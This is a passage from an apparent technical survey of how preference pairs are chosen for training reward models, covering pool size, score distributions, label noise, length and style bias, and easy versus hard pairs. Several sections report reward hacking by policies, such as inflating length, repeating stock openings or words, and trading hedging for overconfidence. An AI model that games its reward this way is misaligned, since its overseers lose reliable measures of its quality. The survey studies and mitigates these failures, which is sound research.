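A larger N again helped when pairs were few. With 2,048 pairs, N = 16 reached the same accuracy as N = 2 did with 8,192 pairs, but it required twice as many generated answers (32,768 versus 16,384). Best-versus-worst pairs did better than best-versus-random pairs in small datasets and about as well in large ones. Three other generators gave the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs when data was scarce.

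This time N = 2 never overtook the larger values, although connectivity still fell as N rose. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that coverage mattered less because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over the possible responses. Alternatively, the frozen features may have let the linear layer apply what it learned from extreme pairs to closer ones. The evidence that a large N can do lasting harm comes only from the synthetic data.

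The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when labels are cheap, with the saved generation used to make more pairs. A large N saves labelling only if the judge can pick the best candidate from the whole set at once, as people may be able to do with images. The paper's upper limit of about log₂ N pairwise comparisons for finding the best candidate is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, and a tournament among 16 candidates takes 15 comparisons. At N = 16, a judge comparing two candidates at a time would make 30,720 comparisons to produce the 2,048 pairs, against 8,192 for the equally accurate N = 2 dataset.

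Huang and Goyal found that raising N from 5 to 8 improved a preference-trained policy by about one point on a chat benchmark. They suspect the gains were small because all the candidates came from one model, which limits how much the responses can differ.

### Between mass and filtered generators

Changing N affects every margin at once, while changing the base distribution can widen some margins and narrow others. Pukdee and colleagues define the between mass of a better response y and a worse response y′ as F(y) − F(y′), the share of the pool ranked above y′ and no higher than y. The larger this share, the faster the margin between the two responses grows with N.

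If the generator writes B more often, A becomes easier to tell from C but harder to tell from B. Suppose it now writes B 40% of the time and each of the other four answers 15% of the time. The between mass of A and C rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so their margin grows by 0.80 per extra candidate instead of 0.51. The margin between A and B grows by 0.16 per extra candidate instead of 0.22.

Between mass alone doesn't determine how fast a margin grows, because the growth rate depends on the ratio of the two values of F. In the original pool, every pair of neighbours has a between mass of 0.20, but the D–E margin grows three times as fast as the A–B margin. When the developer draws rejected responses from the whole pool, the same between mass produces faster growth near the bottom of the pool.

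Dropping weak generators or removing low-scoring answers before selection also changes the base distribution. If a filter removes D and E and the other three answers become equally likely, the A–B margin at N = 8 grows from 1.71 to 3.21. The filter spreads out the scores of the remaining answers, which helps if later decisions concern only good answers. But it also removes every comparison with D or E, so the reward model has to score such answers using what it learned from A, B and C.

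This matters most when later comparisons pair a response the filter would keep with one it would remove. For safety, Pukdee and colleagues advise keeping many mediocre responses that are not obviously dangerous, so that harmful and acceptable answers are further apart in the pool. For reasoning, they recommend many nearly correct solutions, and for general use, a broad range of medium- to high-quality responses.

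They tested this by oversampling or undersampling one band of the generator's responses at a time. Each band covered 30% of the responses to a prompt, ranked by reward score. Oversampling raised a band's share to about 68%, and undersampling cut it to about 8%. They then trained on 512 best-versus-random pairs at N = 4 and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Test | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
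|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | Favouring the lowest band | Favouring the highest band, thinning out low bands |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Thinning out the middle band | Favouring the highest band |
| UltraFeedback (general) | Thinning out medium to high bands | Favouring medium to high bands |

The clearest result is for safety, where a pool concentrated on the best answers substantially reduced accuracy. This would make sense if the pool had few candidates between harmful and acceptable responses.

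The generator was already strong on GSM8K, which explains why the result seems to contradict the advice to keep near-misses. Its answers clustered around a reward score of 25, about the average for correct test answers, while wrong test answers averaged about 15. Thinning out the middle of the generator's range therefore removed answers that were as good as the correct ones. A developer could predict this only by knowing roughly where the test answers fall in the pool.

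The arithmetic test also left out some of the hardest cases. The labelling reward model often scored wrong solutions above correct ones, so the researchers kept only test pairs in which the correct solution scored at least 2 points higher. For UltraFeedback, the best and worst pools differed only slightly in how tightly their scores clustered, which the researchers describe as weaker evidence but compatible with their account.

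### When the labeller makes mistakes

A real judge doesn't always identify the best candidate. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested language-model judges on the work of research agents and found them less reliable at picking the one verified answer from a group with four to seven flawed alternatives than at scoring single pairs. A larger N can therefore make the judge's task harder as well as longer.

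Best-versus-worst pairing reduces the effect of such errors, because the judge is less likely to confuse the two ends of a large set. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for very large N. If the labeller's predicted preferences are never wrong by more than ε, the label on a best-versus-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε.

They also trained reward models on half of a human-labelled dataset of Reddit summaries, then used a labeller trained on the same half to create more pairs from a policy's summaries. N was 64 except where the table gives another value. The last column shows how often a separate rating model rated the reward model's pick from 64 new summaries above a single sample.

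| Pairs added to the human data | Accuracy on human test pairs | Best-of-64 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two samples (N = 2) | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best versus random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best versus worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With this labeller, best-versus-worst pairing was clearly better, whereas the two procedures performed about equally on the large UltraFeedback datasets, where labels were error-free. Keeping only the pairs the labeller was most confident about improved the results further.

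Training on best-versus-random pairs made the reward model less accurate on the human test pairs but better at choosing among the policy's own summaries, so held-out accuracy was a poor measure of how useful these pairs were. The human test pairs contained summaries that the policy was unlikely to write. Repeating the best-versus-worst procedure over several rounds had the same mixed effect. Pace and colleagues attribute the gains to training on the policy's own responses.

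### Best and worst with no real difference

The theory's assumption that no two responses tie often fails for short factual answers, where all N candidates may be correct. A reward model usually still gives them different scores, a fault that *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls oversensitivity. If a developer uses those scores to select the best and worst candidates, the resulting preference label reflects an accidental difference in score.

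In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early colour film. A reward model scored "Color motion-picture photography" 7.719 and "Color cinematography" 7.469, though both answers are correct. Best-versus-worst pairing would mark the first as chosen and train the model to widen the gap. The Bradley-Terry gradient at this margin is 0.44, so the false preference would affect training nearly as much as a pair with tied scores, where the gradient is 0.50.

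Their remedy, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. This average serves as an anchor, and answers that score above it count as good. The anchor for the film prompt was 5.375, so both answers were good and neither became a rejected response. The loss pushes the scores of good answers above the anchor and those of bad answers below it. If the two film answers were the only good ones in their group, the loss would bring their scores closer together by slightly lowering the higher one and raising the other. The method drops a prompt when all its answers fall on the same side of the anchor.

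SAVE also excludes answers that score near the anchor early in training. At first, an answer must score at least 1.1 points above or below the anchor to count. This threshold shrinks to zero by halfway through training.

Wang and colleagues used both methods to update an existing reward model during reinforcement learning, with 16 answers per prompt and the model's own scores as labels. The reward model started with an average accuracy of 76.0% on six benchmarks. Best-versus-worst pairing left it at 76.0% or 76.1%, depending on the policy, while SAVE raised it to 76.7% or 77.3%. Further training on a fixed public dataset gave 76.4%.

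With best-versus-worst pairing, the reward model's accuracy rose from 80.0% to as much as 81.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model can detect subtle errors and resist the influence of style, but fell from 69.2% to 67.7% on JudgeBench. The film example shows how false preferences can arise, but the study doesn't measure how many pairs had this problem or how much of the JudgeBench drop it caused.

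The anchor can also fail when all the answers to a prompt are equally good. If it settles at their average, some answers will fall below it and count as bad. This may help explain why a variant that used each group's actual average as the anchor cut benchmark accuracy to about 69%. SAVE's learned anchor did much better, though which answers count as good still depends on the reward model's own scores.

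Other developers remove doubtful pairs before training. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) discards ties under explicit criteria such as faithfulness and completeness, leaving 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a minimum reward gap between the two responses, then keeps the pairs with the largest gaps, up to four per instruction.

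A minimum gap can also remove the subtle differences that a reward model most needs to learn. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) describes a related problem with the Bradley-Terry loss, which gives small updates to pairs that a network represents almost identically. Some of these pairs are near-duplicates, but others contrast correct code with subtly flawed code. The paper removes pairs with identical ratings, then increases the weight of the remaining pairs that have similar representations. The legal study's explicit criteria can likewise keep a small but real difference while discarding a tie, which a threshold on the reward model's own scores can't reliably do.

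## Pools with a narrow or one-sided range of length and style

In a one-sided pool, the better responses are usually longer, so a reward model can predict many labels by favouring length. In a narrow pool, which some remedies for a one-sided pool produce, the two responses in each pair have almost the same length, so the labels contain little information about how length should affect the score. The reward model still ends up with some preference about length, which matters when the policy writes longer or shorter answers than those in the pool. Lists, headings, hedging and other features of style can cause the same two problems.

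### One-sided pools

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon for training a language model after pretraining, reports response lengths in three public datasets. In Arena Human Preference, chosen responses averaged 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. The difference was smaller in HelpSteer3 (439 and 373) and HH-RLHF (79 and 73). *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) also found that preferred responses were longer, in comparisons of answers to clinical cases. In those comparisons, higher preference scores were associated with worse ratings on safety-critical criteria.

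Longer answers may deserve some of these wins because they can contain more information. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response was the chosen one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (a dataset of human judgments on long answers to questions), 59.6% in the StackExchange data and 63.1% in RLCD. A rule that predicts labels from a single feature can do much better when one generator supplies all the chosen responses and another supplies all the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that, for any yes-or-no feature, the rule's accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two generators' rates of using the feature. A feature in 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses therefore predicts 75% of labels. These differences can also cancel out across a dataset while staying large within mathematics or code,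 so a check of the whole pool can miss them.

A slight preference for longer answers in the comparison data can become a strong one in the reward model. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, but the trained reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same question. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward score remained.

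They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. The judges' preference for longer answers doesn't fully explain this result, because they preferred the longest of eight samples from the starting model only 48% of the time, even though those samples were longer than the length-trained policy's answers.

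Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for the source of such biases in the training pairs of four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the response with list-style formatting 65.5% of the time when only one response had it, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked people to compare the versions.

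The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs but on only about 15% of the structure pairs. The training data was more imbalanced for structure, but the models erred less on it because people also liked the structured versions. Jargon looks more like a shortcut, since the models had a strong preference even though the labels were only slightly imbalanced. The evidence is correlational, because the comparison doesn't include reward models trained on the same data without the imbalance.

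### What a narrow pool leaves undetermined

Suppose a reward model adds w points to a response's score for every 100 words, and has to learn w from the labels. If the two responses in a pair differ in length by d hundred words, the label's information about w is

p(1 − p) · d²

where p is the probability that the judge prefers the longer response. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the judge could go either way. It approaches zero when other differences make the outcome almost certain, because the judge would then pick the same response whatever length was worth. The factor d² is there because an error in w changes the margin in proportion to d. Information adds up over independent pairs, and the standard error of w is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

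The table compares two pools of 10,000 near-even pairs. The last column assumes that length has no effect and the learned w is one standard error too high.

| Typical length difference | Total information | Standard error of w | Predicted preference for a response 400 words longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 2,500 | 0.02 | 52% |
| 10 words | 25 | 0.2 | 69% |

The second pool would need a million pairs to match the precision of the first. Held-out accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because the test pairs also differ by about 10 words, and the error changes the margin by only 0.02 when the difference in length is that small.

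The calculation assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the labels are independent. It also assumes that the effect of length is linear up to 400 words, which the narrow pool can't confirm, and that length differences are unrelated to the other features that affect the score. If those other features largely determine the label for most pairs, so that p is 0.95 or 0.05, the standard error in the narrow pool rises to 0.46 and the last figure in the table to 86%. If they correlate at 0.9 with the length difference, the standard error is 2.3 times as large, so a one-sided pool can also leave the effect of length uncertain, even when its responses vary widely in length.

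A reward model returns a single score with no measure of its uncertainty. Where the labels provide little information, that score depends heavily on what the network learned in pretraining. In a linear model trained by plain gradient descent, p(1 − p)d² also determines how fast w moves from its starting value to the value that fits the data. Training on pairs that differ by 10 words closes about 2% of this gap in the time that training on pairs that differ by 100 words closes 90%. In a large network, w can also change as a side effect of learning something else. If the pretrained network represents length and detail in similar ways, learning to reward detail will also raise the scores of long answers.

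*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test on real reward models. For each school arithmetic question, the researchers collected a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded version of the correct answer. Padding raised the average length of the correct answers from 171 words to 477. An older reward model performed at chance when the wrong and correct answers had similar lengths, but often picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer reward models were less likely to pick the correct answer when it was padded.

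Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long responses. That is plausible, but the newer models also differ from the older one in architecture and in the rest of their training data. The padded answers were about 300 words longer than the alternatives. If the curated pairs rarely differed that much in length, they left the effect of such a large difference undetermined, and the penalty could have arisen without the models learning from those pairs that long answers are worse.

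*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) divided training responses into four groups by length. Reward models that output a score judged long texts about equally well whichever group they had trained on, which suggests that they can apply what they learn from short texts to long ones. Generative reward models, which write out their judgment, tended to do better after training on longer texts. But the experiment varied the overall length of the responses, while a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss learns about length from the difference in length within each pair.

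### Matching and balancing lengths

A developer can remove a length shortcut by discarding pairs. Matching keeps only pairs in which the two responses have nearly the same length. Balancing allows pairs with large length differences but discards pairs until, at each size of difference, the longer response wins as often as the shorter one.

Matching responses on length removes the shortcut because length can no longer explain the labels, but it also creates a narrow pool. Suppose the length differences in 10,000 near-even pairs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 words. Only about 8% of the pairs differ by less than 10 words. Training on those alone raises the standard error of w, the weight on length per 100 words, from 0.02 to 1.2. An estimate one standard error too high is then enough to make the model predict a 99% preference for a response 400 words longer.

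Balancing keeps most of the information about length but can distort it, because it discards pairs based on which response won. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the pairs at some length difference, but only because longer responses are more often better. To balance these pairs, the developer drops a third of the longer response's wins. Among equally good answers, where the longer response had won half the time, it now wins only 40%, and the reward model learns to score it 0.41 points lower than an equally good shorter one. Balancing would have given the right result if the original 60% had come from the judges' preference for length.

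Singhal and colleagues used balancing, and its effects differed between datasets. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. Accuracy also fell on StackExchange, but simulated judges preferred answers from the policy trained with the balanced reward model 57% of the time, and those answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, judges preferred the policy from the balanced reward model only 44% of the time. Balancing also discards data. Given how often the longer response won, it can keep at most 81% of the StackExchange pairs and 74% of the RLCD pairs.

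The same researchers had more success adding pairs. In each new pair, they labelled a prompt's rejected answer as preferred to a chosen answer from a different prompt. This reduced the correlation with length to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets without lowering accuracy. Chosen answers tend to be longer, so the off-topic answer, now labelled as worse, would often have been the longer of the two. The researchers hadn't designed the method to target length. The effect on policies was again mixed. Judges preferred the new policy to the standard one 58% of the time on StackExchange and 44% on RLCD.

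Other methods keep all the pairs and change the model. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained a second network to capture the length bias, so that the main reward model could learn the remaining preferences. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) proposed an adaptive correction to reduce length bias without losing accuracy. According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues had observed that earlier corrections often went too far.

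### Rewriting one feature at a time

A developer can also add pairs that supply the missing contrast. A few pairs with large length differences can add a lot of information about length, because the information in a pair grows with the square of the difference. For example, 100 near-even pairs that differ by 400 words contain 16 times as much information about length as 10,000 pairs that differ by 10 words. Adding those 100 pairs to the narrow pool would reduce the 69% in the earlier table to 55%, provided the judges don't favour length themselves when assessing them.

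Rewriting a response can change its length or style without changing its content. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generated pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. Bharadwaj and colleagues started from pairs in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, kept the original label and continued training the reward models on the new pairs.

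Averaged over five features, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark, hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

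The design helps explain the increases, because the added feature always appears in the rejected response. The new pairs therefore form a one-sided pool in the opposite direction. This helps when a reward model scores a feature too highly, but before the extra training the models had favored structure about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did. A developer therefore has to measure the bias before adding such pairs. Adding the feature to the chosen response in some pairs and to the rejected response in others would avoid teaching the model that the feature is always bad.

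DynaCF uses rewritten responses to find unreliable pairs and does not add the rewrites to the training data. Liu and colleagues apply fixed rules to each chosen response to remove headings, shorten repetitive text or make the tone more neutral. The current reward model scores both versions during training. If the original scores 2.0 above the rejected response and the rewrite scores only 1.4 above it, the change of 0.6 cuts the pair's weight in the loss from 1 to 0.4. The weight falls further if the rejected response outscores the rewrite, but never below 0.1.

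The reward models were trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on RM-Bench. On the hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. Guessing would give 50%, so on the hard comparisons the smaller model no longer favored the more elaborate answer overall, but it was still no better than chance at picking the better one.

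The extra scoring increased the resources needed for training by 12% to 13%. Computing the weights only once, before training, reduced the smaller model's accuracy on hard comparisons to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Adding the rewritten pairs to the training data lowered its average score on three benchmarks from 74.9 to 74.4 or 73.8, depending on how much weight those pairs received. The method rewrites only chosen responses, so it can miss shortcuts that depend on the rejected ones.

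### Penalties and corrections to the score

Many developers leave the reward model unchanged and penalise length while they train the policy. Chang and colleagues reduced the scores of overlong responses when those scores were positive. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusted rewards for length and gave concise responses a bonus only if they were also good. Neither report compares its final training run with one that left out the length adjustment, so it is hard to tell how much the adjustment contributed to their benchmark gains.

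In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without a length penalty. They trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens and left accuracy on multiple-choice questions unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer, fell from 56% to 41%, while its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

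Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models already score low. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. The penalty therefore shifted the policy from length to confidence, both of which the reward model scored highly. The experiment used one small policy and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

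Correcting a reward model's scores after training can fail in a similar way. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that estimates how score changes with length and subtracts that trend. Across all prompts in a chat benchmark, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation became negative for all four state-of-the-art reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before the correction. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation across all prompts is the wrong measure for it.

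They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature. The outcome depends on which responses the policy produces after training. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in those responses. Of 30 published studies of such corrections, they found none that reported enough evidence to show the correction had worked.

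*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds penalties as new shortcuts appear. Every five training steps, a language model reads a sample of the policy's responses and describes any undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour. A second language model checks every response for these patterns, and each match subtracts half a point.

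In clinical counselling, the policy trained only on the reward model began about 60% of its replies with "Okay". In creative writing, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". External benchmark scores, shown in the table, declined late in training even as the reward model's scores kept rising.

| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, late in training | Evolving penalties, best | Evolving penalties, late in training |
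|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties improved even the best result, so they did more than stopping training early would have. They require a judge to check every response and a large model to propose them. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the patterns they found, but this did not prevent new reward hacking. Adding known contrasts to the pool may therefore not be enough when the policy can find others.

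### Caution towards unfamiliar responses

A developer who can't list every shortcut can instead lower the scores of unusual responses. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The prediction error should be larger for unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of it from the score. Training the network requires only prompts and sampled responses, not preference labels. At selection time, the method adds about as much computation as scoring the responses with the reward model.

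The method was tested by choosing the best of up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On school arithmetic, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the caution term, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy with the reward model alone fell to 1.7%, and the caution term raised this to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model's score and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1%, so in that test caution limited the damage from a poor reward model but didn't make its scores useful.

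The method also measures familiarity against the policy's own samples, which stand in for the reward model's training data. If the policy usually writes 600-word answers but the preference pairs contained only 200-word ones, the long answers will look familiar and receive little or no penalty. Training the predictor on responses from the preference pool would address this mismatch but also penalise good answers that are longer than those in the pool.

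## Experiments on easy and hard pairs

After collecting candidate responses, a developer still has to choose which pairs to train on. The two responses in an easy pair differ a lot in quality, while those in a hard pair are nearly equal. Easy pairs worked better in some experiments, hard pairs in others, and pairs with large but not extreme differences in one. Many of these experiments trained policies with DPO instead of training a separate reward model, so their results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

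### Results that favour easy pairs

Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (2026), measured a pair's difficulty by the margin between the scores that an oracle reward model gives its two responses, treating those scores as the truth. They trained reward models, and they trained policies with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Easier pairs gave better results throughout, especially with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the training compute.

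In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) selected preference pairs without an oracle. They trained a first reward model on HH-RLHF, ranked the training pairs by the absolute margin it gave them, and trained a second reward model on the pairs with the largest margins. They trained a policy with each reward model, and GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. Training on the best share of pairs for each model (40% to 60%) raised the win rate from 64.8% to 69.9% for OpenLLaMA 3B, from 80.1% to 89.8% for Llama-2 7B and from 64.3% to 75.0% for Mistral 7B.

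The reward models ordered about as many of the 1,000 test pairs correctly as before. Their "calibrated accuracy" rose, but this measure applies the logistic function to each margin, so it can increase when scores spread out, even if no pair changes order. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the policies improved. Training on the pairs with the smallest margins, however, lowered accuracy to below 50%.

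Lin and colleagues also argue for consistent margins. For a pair whose better response wins with probability p, they compare the loss from one correct label with the average loss over both possible labels, weighted by their probabilities. The two differ by (1 − p) times the margin, which is zero for an exact tie. Their proof averages 1 − p and the margin separately, although 1 − p depends on the margin. The experiments support their selection rule better than the proof does.

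In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained only DPO policies. They split a dataset in half, trained a DPO model on one half and computed its loss on each pair in the other. They classed a pair as difficult if its loss, averaged over three such models, was high. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. For four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the win rate by 9% to 16% over DPO on all pairs. Training on the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them by difficulty, so most of the gain came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

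When the two responses are very similar, DPO can lower the policy's probability of writing either of them, a problem that a separate reward model doesn't have. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, defined by the difference between the two responses' AI ratings. The easiest pairs gave the best policy. But the hard pairs did help when the researchers trained the policy to imitate the chosen response and ignored the rejected one, so those pairs contained useful information that DPO had failed to extract.

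### Results that favour hard pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They scored every pair with an existing DPO model and kept the 10% with the smallest implicit margins. These margins are signed, so the selection starts with the pairs where the DPO model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one.

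They used the selected pairs to train reward models from Gemma-2-2B and DPO policies from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. The table gives the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the policies' win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

| Training data | Reward model: smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO policy: smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
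| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat a random 10% every time. Reward models trained on them did better than those trained on the full dataset only on SHP. The policies did about as well as with all pairs or better, but most differences are small. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points before any adjustment for length.

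### Large but not extreme differences

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, controlled the margin more directly. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from the policy, scored them with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and picked answers at seven points in the score distribution. Pairing answers from different points gave 21 kinds of pair. For each of four starting models, they trained one DPO policy per kind of pair, 84 in all, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with positions in standard deviations (SD) from the prompt's mean reward.

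| Rejected response | Chosen: mean | Chosen: +1 SD | Chosen: +2 SD | Chosen: highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 37.7% | 39.2% | 42.6% | 43.1% |
| −2 SD | 38.8% | 44.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| −1 SD | 31.3% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 47.8% |
| Mean | – | 36.0% | 47.8% | 47.7% |
| +1 SD | – | – | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| +2 SD | – | – | – | 25.9% |

Xiao and colleagues recommend a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, though the table shows that its exact position matters little within a broad middle range. With a chosen response at +2 SD, moving the rejected one from −2 SD up to the mean lowered performance by only 0.4 points, while moving it down to the lowest sample lowered performance by 5.6. If scores were normally distributed, the lowest of 200 would lie about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, not much further than −2. The lowest-scoring answers may therefore be unusual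 failures from which the policy learns little about ordinary ones. Training on the highest and lowest answers also produced the lowest training loss, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting.

The size of the margin can't explain the whole pattern. Three cells in the table have a margin of exactly two standard deviations, and their win rates rise from 38.8% to 43.7% to 47.8% as both responses get better. Two of the other three starting models show the same rise. DPO raises the policy's probability of writing the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so a better chosen response may help for reasons that don't apply to a reward model.

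### How strongly each pair changes the model

A pair's weight in the Bradley-Terry gradient, σ(−margin), falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4, so one pair at 0 has about as much weight as 28 pairs at 4. If a reward model has learned 80% of its training pairs to a margin of 4 and still gives the other 20% a margin of 0, those hard pairs supply 87% of the total weight. Easy pairs drive early training but contribute little once the model has learned them.

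Qi and colleagues use this weight to justify selecting pairs with small margins, but they measured the margins with one model and trained another. A DPO policy starts as a copy of its reference model, so all its implicit margins start at zero and every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The new model hasn't yet learned the pairs that the older one had learned.

The weight is also only half of the calculation. *When Distance Distracts* shows that, for the linear layer that produces the score, the size of a pair's update is

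σ(−margin) · ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

where h is the network's internal representation of a response. The paper derives an upper bound of the same form for the whole network. Suppose a reward model misorders two nearly identical pieces of code by 1 point, and their representations are 1 unit apart. The update has size 0.73. A refusal and a harmful answer might be 10 units apart, with the model already preferring the refusal by 2 points. That update has size 1.2, although the model needs the correction less.

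Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and gradients of any RewardBench category. NormBT, the paper's reweighting method, raised accuracy on reasoning by 3 to 8 points and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points across two base models and two training sets. Some of the poor results from hard pairs may therefore come from the loss function, and a developer who discards those pairs loses information that a modified loss could use.

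### Wanted and incidental differences

A small distance doesn't have to mean a small difference in quality. A correct proof and a copy with one false step differ in little except correctness. Two equally good answers, one in bullet points and one in prose, can differ in almost every word. Huang and Goyal combine both properties in their distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = [σ(reward margin) − 0.5] / [edit distance + probability distance + 1]

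The reward margin comes from ArmoRM. Edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn one response into the other, and probability distance is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the starting policy gives the two responses. The proof pair would have a high DCRM and the formatting pair a low one.

Across the DPO experiments, a dataset's average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. Using DCRM to re-pair existing responses, with five Mistral answers per prompt, gave a smaller average margin than best-versus-worst pairing (0.018 against 0.021) but reduced the average edit distance from 526 tokens to 339. Training on these pairs, which differed slightly less in quality but had fewer incidental differences, improved a policy trained from Llama-3.2-1B from 19.4% to 21.7%.

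Training a Llama-2 policy on the most similar pairs, regardless of reward margin, raised its score only from 12.6% to 14.8%, while training on pairs chosen by the full DCRM measure raised it to 22.4%. ArmoRM's faults also carry over to DCRM, since any style that ArmoRM rewards counts as a wanted difference.

### Label noise

Judges make more mistakes on hard pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge picks the worse of two responses 45% of the time when the true margin between them is 0.2. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 of their training pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the dataset's labels for the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, and with less than half for the fifth with the smallest margins. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) also found more label noise in harder pairs when an AI judge supplied the labels, so it trained the reward model on easy pairs before hard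 ones.

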